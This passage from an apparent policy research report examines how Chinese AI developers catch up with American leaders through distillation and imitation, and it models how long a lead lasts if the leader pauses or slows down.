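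Toner (2026), a researcher who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, told a Senate committee that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies distilling American models. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and said distillation was widespread in both countries, according to a summary by Georgetown University researchers that accompanies CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

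That distillation happens on a large scale seems hard to doubt. How much capability it transfers is much less clear.

The volume of text was large enough to matter. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, concludes that even a third of that total would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples thought to have gone into R1. By these figures, a third is between 8 and 21 times as large. The exchanges were split very unevenly. MiniMax accounted for 13 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000, or under 1% of the total. Lambert expects DeepSeek's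 exchanges to have had a negligible effect on its next model.

Experiments with public models give a better idea of what distillation can do. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, not far below R1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not by the factor of ten needed to make up for the difference in budgets between frontier companies and firms such as MiniMax.

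The most forceful sceptic, a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that training on another model's answers mainly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. On this view, Chinese companies distil because it is cheaper than paying human experts, and could hire Chinese experts if they lost access. CNAS instead takes the weakness of China's industry for expert data and training environments as a sign of dependence. Both could be right, because a cut-off might hurt for the year or so it takes to build that industry, and much less after that.

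CNAS also argues that skilled firms in a fierce market would not distil on this scale unless it were worthwhile. This is persuasive up to a point, but distillation is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the gain is modest. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the gain directly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

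The timing weakens the strongest version of the accusation against Moonshot. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, as scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. If Moonshot used Fable 5's answers, they probably entered only the last stages of training, though earlier American models could have contributed for longer. None of this evidence gives a figure comparable to the one in Gan's worked example, which attributes 81% of the follower's progress to diffusion.

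### Attempts to close the route

In April 2026 a White House memorandum accused foreign entities of industrial-scale distillation campaigns, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. By July the administration was defending open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of distillation (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). By October it had still not punished any Chinese developer for distillation by adding it to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that most of the action against distillation had come from companies such as Anthropic, which added new technical safeguards.

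Pressure on Chinese AI companies increased in November, when the Commerce Department introduced a new rule and American developers clamped down on distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two together as a threat to methods these companies had long relied on. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), limits on using overseas data centres and stronger safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying Chinese releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

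Because both restrictions came at the same time, we can't tell from the delays how much distillation had been contributing. There is some evidence for the role of compute, since Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing would by itself stretch the usual six months between its major releases to twelve or more, according to The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Compute and distillation are also partly interchangeable, because a developer that takes answers from a rival's model doesn't have to use its own compute to generate them. This is why Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes distillation as a threat to the chip controls.

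Safeguards on American services may also matter less over time. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers. Once one Chinese developer has extracted a capability and released it in an open-weight model, all the others can distill it from that model without further access to Claude or GPT.

### Theft in simulated races

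Real thefts may stay hidden for years, so some researchers study how people act in simulated AI races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which participants act as governments and AI companies. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and took almost 200 hours in total. The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was "one of the most common things seen in all games". Teams also often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so there were several winners.

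The finding about theft rests on the recollections of three lead facilitators, interviewed by an outside expert, and it doesn't give a rate per game. Games can show which moves occur to people under competitive pressure, but not how often real thefts succeed, because the rules and the facilitators decide whether a theft in the game works. Players in these games routinely treated a rival's secrets as something to take, which the race models in the previous section don't allow.

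### What a model may treat as secret

A training method's period of secrecy begins when the developer discovers it. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, later renamed Strawberry, which led to o1. R1 appeared fourteen months after that report but only four months after o1's release. Before the release, rivals had heard rumours but seen no demonstration. It is reasonable to assume that a method stays secret for as long as its owner hides the achievement, plus roughly four to seven months, the range that R1 and the AlphaFold 2 reproduction suggest. The true average is probably longer, because those are two famous successes and a method that nobody managed to reproduce would leave no comparable record.

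A model of open-weight developers should include little or no secrecy about architecture. Weights that a developer keeps to itself don't leak gradually, so a modeller could treat them as completely secret until some random date on which a rival obtains them all. There is too little evidence to estimate the chance of that in a given month, but the break-in at OpenAI is a reason not to set it at zero.

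A developer can keep its training data and environments private for years, but competitors can still copy much of what the model learned from them by using its answers. This copying can begin within a day of release if the developer sells access, but isn't possible for a model reserved for internal use. Know-how spreads as fast as people change jobs, and a newcomer to the field lacks most of it no matter how much others publish.

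Compute is the input that modellers can most safely assume stays with its owner. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts US AI compute at about nine times China's, and that advantage would not spread through published papers or stolen files.

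## How quickly do followers catch up, and what does the lag measure?

DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within four months, but one famous case can't show how far behind followers usually are. Researchers estimate the usual lag by comparing test scores over time. They mostly treat the closed models of American companies as the leaders and open-weight models as the followers, because anyone can test open-weight models. The developer of a closed model sells access to it but keeps the weights.

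These lags therefore describe only developers that release their weights. The leading American companies trail one another by much less. Between 5 and 19 February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models that scored 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January, scored 148.2. A model of a race among the three American companies should start with a lag of weeks, but one that includes open-weight developers needs a lag of months.

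### Counting back to the leader's score

The usual way to measure a calendar lag is to find the first day any leader reached the follower's present score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to the Progress Index, a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The best closed model on 3 December 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368.

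| | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Ergo (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 337 | 323 |
| Release of the weights | 4 November | 1 December |
| First closed model at that level | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | Claude Fable 5, 9 June |
| Lag at release | 64 days | 175 days |
| Lag on 3 December | 93 days | 177 days |
| Capability gap, G, on 3 December | 31 points | 45 points |

Kimi's lag grew by 29 days in the 29 days after its release, although the model hadn't changed. A follower's lag always rises by one day per day until its next release, even if the leader has stopped improving. A lag measured on release day is therefore a low point. A developer that releases a model every six months and is two months behind at each release is five months behind on average.

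Days also don't convert into points at a fixed rate. Ergo was 84 days and 14 points behind Kimi, while Kimi was 93 days and 31 points behind the frontier. A month of lag in the autumn corresponded to about twice as many points as a month in the summer, though these figures are only a rough guide to the leaders' speed because leaders improve in jumps.

Lags at release have varied a lot. Raschka finds 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The figure for R1 equals the number of days between OpenAI's preview of o1 and R1's release.

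### Estimates from three to ten months

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed and open-weight scores since January 2023. For each score that both groups had reached, it measured how much later the open-weight models reached it. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, whereas Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a time in 2024.

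Epoch AI changed the method for its May 2026 analysis. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points. The two analyses provide little evidence that the lag has grown, since four months is well within the earlier interval.

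Lags in particular skills tend to be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests in 2026. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

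A forum analysis, also from 2026, set score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measured the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open model doing so. The recent lag was four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers aren't supposed to see.

| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Lag |
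|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | Average across score levels, near-ties count as level | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | Average across days, near-ties count as level | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, stricter rule | May 2026 | Same, but the open model must score higher | 6 months |
| Forum analysis, public tests | 2026 | Time between first passing each mark | 4–6 months |
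| Forum analysis, private tests | 2026 | Time between first passing each mark | 8–10 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | July 2026 | Closed models with similar results | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | One model on one day | 3 months |

Much of the disagreement about the lag comes from how to decide when a follower has caught up. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the results. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous, and requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's instead raises the average lag from four months to six.

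A model's measured lag can depend heavily on what counts as catching up. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release by Raschka's measure, which requires a follower to match the leader's score. It was not behind on Epoch AI's index, which counts a small deficit as a tie.

The estimates also average over different things. Raschka's figures for single models depend on the day he chose, while Epoch's 2026 average covers the whole cycle between releases. Methods that count only score levels followers have already reached leave out every gap that is still open. If followers are taking longer to match the newest closed models than older ones, an average calculated this way won't show it until they catch up.

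### Which way the errors run

Developers can tune a model to public tests by training it on similar problems or by letting the test questions slip into the training data. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models probably do more of this, which makes the measured lag too short. The error could be large, since the lag in the forum analysis was nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Some of that difference may instead come from how the models are hosted. To keep their questions private, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score, which would make the lag on private tests look too long.

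Saturation, where models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, hides progress at the top. If the leader scores 97% and the follower 95%, the measured gap is two points even if the leader could solve far harder problems. This makes G look too small. It also makes the lag look too short under any rule that counts nearly equal scores as a tie, because scores near 100% are hard to tell apart. Adding harder tests to an index reduces the problem.

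Followers also lag more on some abilities than on others, so an average can overstate or understate the lag on the ability that matters. AISI tested Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific hacking skill, and it performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier.

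AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Still, if a race depends on long autonomous work, such as AI systems doing AI research, followers are probably further behind than the lag measured on short questions.

Leaders also hold back some of their strongest models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so public scores make the lag look too short. Followers have unreleased models too, so the size of the error depends on the difference between the two delays. If leaders finish a model three months before releasing it and followers one month before, a public lag of three months corresponds to a real lag of five. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays, and a leader may have reasons to conceal them.

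A few smaller errors make followers look slower than they are. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July but scheduled the release of its weights for the end of the month, so dating the model by its weights release adds about two weeks to Moonshot's lag. If testers try more closed models than open ones, a closed model is also more likely to reach a given score early by luck.

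The true lag in general capability is probably longer than the three or four months that public indexes give. Tuning and unreleased models both lower that estimate, and they appear to matter more than the errors that raise it. Six to nine months seems a reasonable central range for the best open-weight models, although the upper end is a guess because of the unreleased models.

Even a correct lag is a poor measure of how much better the leader is. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although AISI put it only four to seven months behind. Both can be right, because progress was unusually fast over that period. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result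 does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps.

A study by Lyptus Research can be used to convert the lag into a difference in ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of hacking task that models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trail by about 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks roughly half as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would limit them to tasks about a quarter as long.

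### Convergence without copying

Many developers have moved closer to the frontier since 2024. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, the gap to the twentieth by 61%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%.

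The analysis covered 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its best model, across eight categories including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For every 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its new model gained an extra 4.8 points in that category. Ten of the 12 developers tended to gain more where they were further behind.

Chance could explain part of such a result. If a model's rating is too low by chance, its developer will seem further behind and then seem to improve more. Raman and colleagues corrected for this. Using two random halves of the same votes, they estimated that chance alone would produce about 1 point of extra improvement for every 10 points behind, not 4.8.

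This is consistent with copying, since a follower that is further behind has more to copy, but doesn't show that copying occurred. A gap can be wide because the developer's old model was weak or because the rival's model was strong. If followers copy, the rival's strength should matter in itself. Of two developers with equally weak old models, the one facing a stronger rival has more to learn from and should produce the better new model.

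Raman and colleagues separated the effect of a rival's strength from that of a developer's own weakness and found no sign that developers improve more where a rival is strong. When the rival scored 10 points higher, the developer's new model scored 0.8 points lower on average, with a standard error of 1.2 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to +1.5 points. Developers improved most where they had been weak, whether or not the rival was unusually strong.

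This counts against the idea that developers catch up mainly by copying rivals one category at a time, for example by distilling the answers of whichever model is best at coding. It is weaker evidence about general methods, because the calculation removes any change that affected all developers and categories in the same quarter. A technique that improved most abilities at once, as reasoning training did, would therefore have little effect on the result. The study cannot identify why developers catch up.

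Diminishing returns, which Raman and colleagues offer as one possible explanation, can produce convergence without any copying. Suppose that every doubling of a developer's total research adds 10 points to its capability. Suppose also that two developers each do 10 units of research a month, the leader started two months earlier, and neither learns from the other.

| Month | Leader's total research | Follower's total research | Capability gap, G | Calendar lag |
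|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 10.0 points | 2 months |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 5.8 points | 2 months |
| 6 | 100 | 80 | 3.2 points | 2 months |

The gap in scores falls by two-thirds in six months, but the lag doesn't change. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the follower was copying.

The gap between the best and tenth-best models also tends to shrink as more models enter a ranking, even if no individual developer has caught up. This can't fully explain the narrowing, because the number of separate developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold. Another possible explanation is saturation, where voters find it harder to tell two answers apart once both are good. Showing that copying contributed requires evidence about how a follower built its model, such as the architecture that Kimi K2 took from DeepSeek-V3.

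### How fast did industrial secrets leak before AI?

Economists measured imitation in other industries long before the current AI competition. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a 1981 study of 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. He and his colleagues examined how long it took to imitate each product legally and what it cost, including research, factories and the start of marketing. For 14 of the products, no imitator had yet appeared, so they used the innovator's own estimates.

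On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. These ratios varied widely between products. For about half the products, the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%. For about one in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that rivals lacked. Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%, and rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

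Mansfield (1985) surveyed 100 American firms about how quickly information reached their rivals. Rivals generally learned of a development decision within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Together the two studies show that an imitator's lag depends on when it starts. Suppose an innovator needs 36 months to bring a product to market, and an imitator needs 70% of that, or about 25 months. An imitator that starts on launch day finishes 25 months behind. If it learns of the project 15 months after the innovator began and starts then, it finishes in month 40, only four months behind. The imitator works at the same speed in both cases, but its lag is shorter in the second because the innovator failed to keep the project secret.

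AI developers catch up in months, whereas these firms often took years, but AI developers also have shorter release cycles. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, and Fable 5.2 was available by early December. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was one version behind and Ergo was two behind.

The o1 case allows a rough comparison with Mansfield's time ratio. OpenAI had been working on the method for at least ten months before it previewed o1, and R1 followed about four months later. If DeepSeek started only when it saw o1, its ratio was about 40% or less, which is quick but not unheard of by the standards of the 1981 study. But DeepSeek already had its learning algorithm by then, so it may have started earlier, which would make the ratio higher.

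In the older studies, the cost of imitation varied so much from product to product, even within four industries, that a single diffusion rate for every design seems a poor assumption. These studies also don't suggest that AI is unique in how easily followers imitate.

### What a modeller can do with the lag

A measured lag can set the starting gap, G, in a model. If the leader has been improving at a steady rate, G is the lag in months multiplied by the leader's monthly progress. A modeller should try a range of lags, perhaps three to ten months for open-weight developers, and, where possible, use a lag measured on the ability that decides the race.

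The lag also sets an upper limit on the diffusion rate, δ. Suppose both developers improve at the same steady pace and the lag stays at six months. The follower is then six months of progress behind and gains one month's worth each month. Even if all of that gain comes from copying, copying closes only one-sixth of the gap, G, each month, so δ can't exceed about 17% a month. If half the gain comes from copying, δ is about 8%. The limit is 33% for a three-month lag and 11% for a nine-month lag. The choice between public and private tests can therefore change the highest plausible diffusion rate by a factor of two or more.

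But the lag sets no minimum for δ. A follower that copies nothing has a δ of zero, yet it can stay six months behind indefinitely by doing as much research as the leader. The lag therefore doesn't determine the catch-up time, which depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. A follower that did no research of its own would get ever closer to a leader that had stopped advancing, but would never draw level.

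All the scores behind these estimates come from a period when the leaders kept improving, so they don't distinguish followers that copy the leaders from followers that don't. To tell the two apart, a modeller needs to see how a follower's progress changes when it loses access to the leader's work but keeps its own chips and staff.

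## How long does a lead last when the follower can copy?

tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down even if no deal with China is possible. Whether Chinese developers would then catch up depends on how copying changes as the gap closes, which a model has to assume. Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the simplest assumption, that copying closes the same share of the gap every month.

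### The gap equation

A follower in this model advances in two ways. Its own research adds *a* units of capability a month, and copying adds δG, the diffusion rate times the capability gap:

follower's speed = a + δG

If the leader moves at speed *v*, the gap grows by v and shrinks by whatever the follower gains:

monthly change in G = v − a − δG

If a follower's own research adds 1 unit of progress a month and copying adds 3.9 times as much, the follower moves at 1 + 3.9 = 4.9 units a month. Gan writes the ratio of 3.9 as *u* = δG/a, where a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research, G is the gap and δ is the share of the gap it copies each month. If the leader is six months ahead and moves at the same steady speed, the gap is 6 × 4.9 = 29.4 units. Copying adds 3.9 units a month, so δ is 3.9/29.4, or about 13.3% a month.

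While both developers move at 4.9, the gap corrects itself. If a lucky month for the leader widened the gap, the follower would have more to copy and would speed up until the gap returned to 29.4.

### When the leader stops

If the leader halts, v is zero and the gap shrinks at the follower's speed. But the follower's speed depends on the gap, so the follower slows down as it approaches. Each unit it gains reduces its monthly copying by δ units, which means that its total speed falls continuously at the rate δ:

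speed after t months = a(1 + u) × e^(−δt)

The follower draws level when there is nothing left to copy, so that only its own research, a, remains. The catch-up time is therefore how long its speed takes to fall from a(1 + u) to a:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ

In the example, this is ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap, G | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 4.9 |
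| 3 | 17.3 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.0 |

The follower closes half the gap in less than four months and takes another eight to close the rest. Copying provides 80% of its progress on the day the leader stops, but 59% over the whole year, because its own research contributes 12 of the 29.4 units it gains.

The calendar lag before the halt was G/(a + δG). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

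catch-up time ÷ calendar lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

The right-hand side contains only u, so the ratio depends only on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. For a follower six months behind, it gives these catch-up times:

| Share of progress copied before the halt | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 25% | 7 months |
| 50% | 8 months |
| 80% | 12 months |
| 90% | 15 months |
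| 95% | 19 months |

The follower that copies most takes longest because the table holds the lag at six months, so a follower that copies more has weaker research of its own.

The table also shows how much the possible length of a pause depends on the measured lag. If copying provides 80% of progress, catch-up takes about twice as long as the lag. The 93-day lag that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro would then allow a pause of about six months, and a ten-month lag would allow a pause of about 20 months.

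### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows to a speed v, but keeps moving, also loses some of its lead. The gap shrinks until the follower's speed has fallen to v as well. At that point a + δG = v, so the gap settles at

G = (v − a)/δ

This is positive only if v is greater than a. The follower can therefore never overtake a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, however well the follower copies. If v is less than a, the follower eventually passes the leader, unless the leader finishes the race first.

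Once the gap has settled, the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader then stopped is ln(v/a)/δ. In the example:

| Leader's speed | Gap settles at | Calendar lag then | Catch-up time then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 (doubled) | 66.3 | 6.8 months | 17.2 months |
| 4.9 (unchanged) | 29.4 | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.8 months | 5.2 months |
| 1 | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 |
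| 0.5 | Follower overtakes after about 16 months | – | – |

A leader that slows to 2 units a month keeps its lead indefinitely, but it gives up more than half of the time it could later spend at a standstill. The loss is gradual, since the gap is still 12 units after a year. A leader moving at 1 unit a month also stays ahead, but within two years the gap shrinks to 1.2 units, which the follower could close in about a month. Gan therefore treats keeping the lead and keeping time to respond as separate goals.

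Doubling the leader's speed eventually adds only 0.8 months to the lag, and no speed can raise the lag above 1/δ, about 7.5 months, because a faster leader also gives the follower more to copy. Doubling the speed does add 5.2 months to the catch-up time, so racing ahead now in order to pause later has some merit, but each further 5.2 months of pause requires another doubling.

Whether a very slow leader wins the race depends on how far away the decisive capability is. A leader moving at half a unit a month covers about 8 units before the follower passes it, so it would be first to reach a capability 7 units away but not one 10 units away.

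A lead also grows back after a pause. If the leader stops for six months, the gap shrinks to 9.1 units. When the leader resumes at 4.9 units a month, the follower is moving at only 2.2 because it has less to copy. The gap recovers to about 20 units in six months and 25 in a year. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research, at 4.9 units a month, would draw level during the pause, and the lead would never return.

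A leader that loses its lead can regain it. If the leader in the example stopped for two years, the follower would draw level after one year and be 12 units ahead after two. But the follower would then have nobody to copy and would be moving at 1 unit a month, so a leader that restarted at 4.9 units a month would pass it about three months later. Gan finds the same thing in a more detailed version of the model. A leader that waits 36 months while its rival keeps working falls behind but still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Being behind for a year or more could still matter a great deal if the follower can use its temporary advantage, for instance in a military confrontation.

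### Restricting copying or restricting research

Governments could try to lengthen catch-up time by making copying harder, through better security and action against distillation, or by weakening the follower's own research, mainly through controls on chips. If a restriction takes effect on the day the leader stops, the example gives these catch-up times in months:

| Size of the cut | Cut to own research, a | Cut to copying, δ |
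|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 10% | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| 90% | 27.8 | 24.8 |
| 100% | Never catches up | 29.4 |

Gan shows that a small percentage cut in the follower's own research lengthens the calendar lag by that percentage, while the same cut in copying lengthens it by that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. For small cuts, the two policies are equally useful in this example only because the catch-up time happens to be twice the lag. Restricting copying adds more to the lag when the follower copies more than it does here, and restricting research adds more when it copies less.

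Large cuts work differently, because copying alone never closes the gap completely.

Security has a second benefit if the leader intends to restart. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) points out that American companies are far from secure against state spying, so China could obtain superhuman AI soon after they build it. Slowing down while improving security might therefore produce a larger lead when it matters most.

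The gap equation supports this if the security works. Suppose the leader pauses for six months and halves δ from the first day. The gap falls to 14.8 units instead of 9.1. After the restart, it returns to 29.4 in about six months and keeps growing towards 58.8, a lag of twelve months instead of six. But nobody has shown that six months of effort could halve diffusion. Better security at OpenAI would not stop others from learning from published papers, or stop Chinese developers from distilling each other's open-weight models.

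### Other ways copying could work

Gan's law is convenient, but there is little direct evidence for it. It implies that developers should improve more where a rival is strong. Raman and colleagues did not find this, but their method would miss general techniques, and the law could still hold for those. Other laws fit the same starting facts (a gap of 29.4 units, a lag of six months and a follower moving at 4.9 units a month) but lead to very different results when the leader stops.

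| How copying works | Months until the follower draws level |
|---|---|
| The follower reproduces everything after six months | 6 |
| Copying cannot exceed 3.9 units a month, and would otherwise close 30% of the gap | 9 |
| Copying closes 13.3% of the gap each month | 12 |
| Copying ends on the day the leader stops | 29 |

**A fixed delay.** Reproducing a method may take a fixed time, whatever the size of the gap. DeepSeek's work on R1, such as trying out ways to reward the model, would have taken about as long if OpenAI had released nothing after o1. If the delay is six months and the leader stops, the follower continues at full speed until it has reproduced everything the leader did, and it catches up six months after the leader stops.

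**No further copying.** At the other extreme, the leader might cut off all access when it stops. The follower's own research, at 1 unit a month, then takes 29.4 months to close the gap. A follower that had kept pace without ever copying would instead be doing 4.9 units of research a month and would catch up in six months. "No diffusion" can therefore give the longest catch-up time in the table or the shortest, depending on whether the modeller holds the follower's research rate or its past progress fixed.

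A follower with limited absorptive capacity may have more to copy than it can use. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of compute makes it harder to run experiments and train bigger models, and that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A model can represent this limit as a ceiling on copying. If the follower can absorb at most 3.9 units a month, it copies at that rate while the gap is large and slows only near the end. It draws level after 6 to 12 months, depending on how fast it would copy without the ceiling. With the 30% in the table, the ceiling applies for the first 3.3 months, and the remaining 13 units take another 5.3 months.

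The ceiling makes a bigger difference if the leader speeds up. Under Gan's law, the follower would copy faster in response, and the gap would settle at a new level. With the ceiling, the follower cannot go faster than 4.9 units a month, so if the leader moved at 6, its lead would grow by 1.1 units every month it kept up that pace.

Absorptive capacity could also depend on the follower's own research, because people who do research are better at understanding other people's. Suppose δ is proportional to a. If a stays at 1, the follower still takes 12 months to catch up. But halving its research would also halve its copying, so catching up would take 24 months instead of 16. If this is how copying works, controls on chips are considerably more effective than the earlier table suggests.

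Parrack warns that China could take up much or all of the American lead "overnight" by stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets. None of the laws above includes such a jump. A modeller can add one by giving each month a small chance that G drops to zero. At an illustrative 2% a month, the chance that a theft ends the lead before the twelve months are up is about one in five. A leader that didn't notice the theft would go on planning around a gap that no longer existed.

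A follower that finds less and less to copy could also move staff and chips into its own research. If a doubled to 2 on the day the leader stopped, catch-up under Gan's law would take about 8 months instead of 12.

So a leader with the same measured lead could pause for 6 months or for 29, depending on a law that nobody has tested. A real slowdown would provide some evidence. If the leader slowed from 4.9 to 2 units a month, the calendar lag would stay at 6 months under a fixed delay but fall to less than 4 under Gan's law. The difference would take a while to show, and by then the leader would have given up much of its lead.

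In practice, several copying laws probably operate together. Published methods take time to reproduce, which suggests a delay. Distillation helps less as the student approaches its teacher, which is closer to copying a constant share of the gap. Because some of the copying would be delayed but wouldn't fade, a cautious planner should expect a lead shorter than the twelve months that Gan's law gives.

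### Where the twelve months comes from

Research speeds are constant in the example. Gan's main calibration lets research accelerate, as it would if AI systems did more and more of the work. As in Gan's three-company race, capability runs from 0 to 1 over the period from automated engineering to superhuman science. A given amount of compute produces research ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the beginning. Compute also doubles every six months, but it has diminishing returns, so quadrupling it only doubles research speed.

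In this version δ is 10.6% a month, and copying provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The catch-up time is again 12 months. With the same starting values, it would be about 16 months if the follower's own research did not speed up during the pause. This acceleration is also why halving δ lengthens the catch-up time to only 14.9 months, compared with 16.3 in the simpler model.

Gan took two targets from the AI Futures Project, a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. He chose δ and the follower's research speed to fit them, so δ, like the 81%, is not a measurement. The project puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

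In other words, the 81% is the group's judgment about copying in another form. It can't serve as independent evidence that copying is important. It is also sensitive to the lag. Keeping the twelve months but varying the lag across the group's own range, Gan's simpler model gives:

| Calendar lag | Share of progress copied | Diffusion rate, δ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 23.5% a month |
| 6 months | 80% | 13.2% a month |
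| 8 months | 58% | 7.3% a month |

Gan also tried a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18 and found a share of 82% and a δ of 11.2%. He fitted both versions to the same six and twelve months, which makes the stability of the results less reassuring.

For the follower to need a full year, the calibration has to make its own research very weak. At the same capability and date, the follower's research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed, which the leader could achieve with 1.7% of its compute. Chinese developers have far more compute than that. The national compute ratio is nine to one, and Parrack puts the ratio between a leading American company and its Chinese counterpart at 3.5 to one. Parrack estimates that this makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which would put the follower's own research at 53% of the leader's speed.

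Gan's paper includes variations that show how much the follower's research speed matters. With the lag still at six months, a follower at 42% of the leader's speed catches up in 7.6 months, and one at 71%, which needs no copying to keep pace, catches up in 6.0. Parrack's company-level figure falls between these, at roughly seven months. With the national ratio of nine to one and Gan's assumption about diminishing returns, the follower would be at about a third of the leader's speed and take between eight and nine months.

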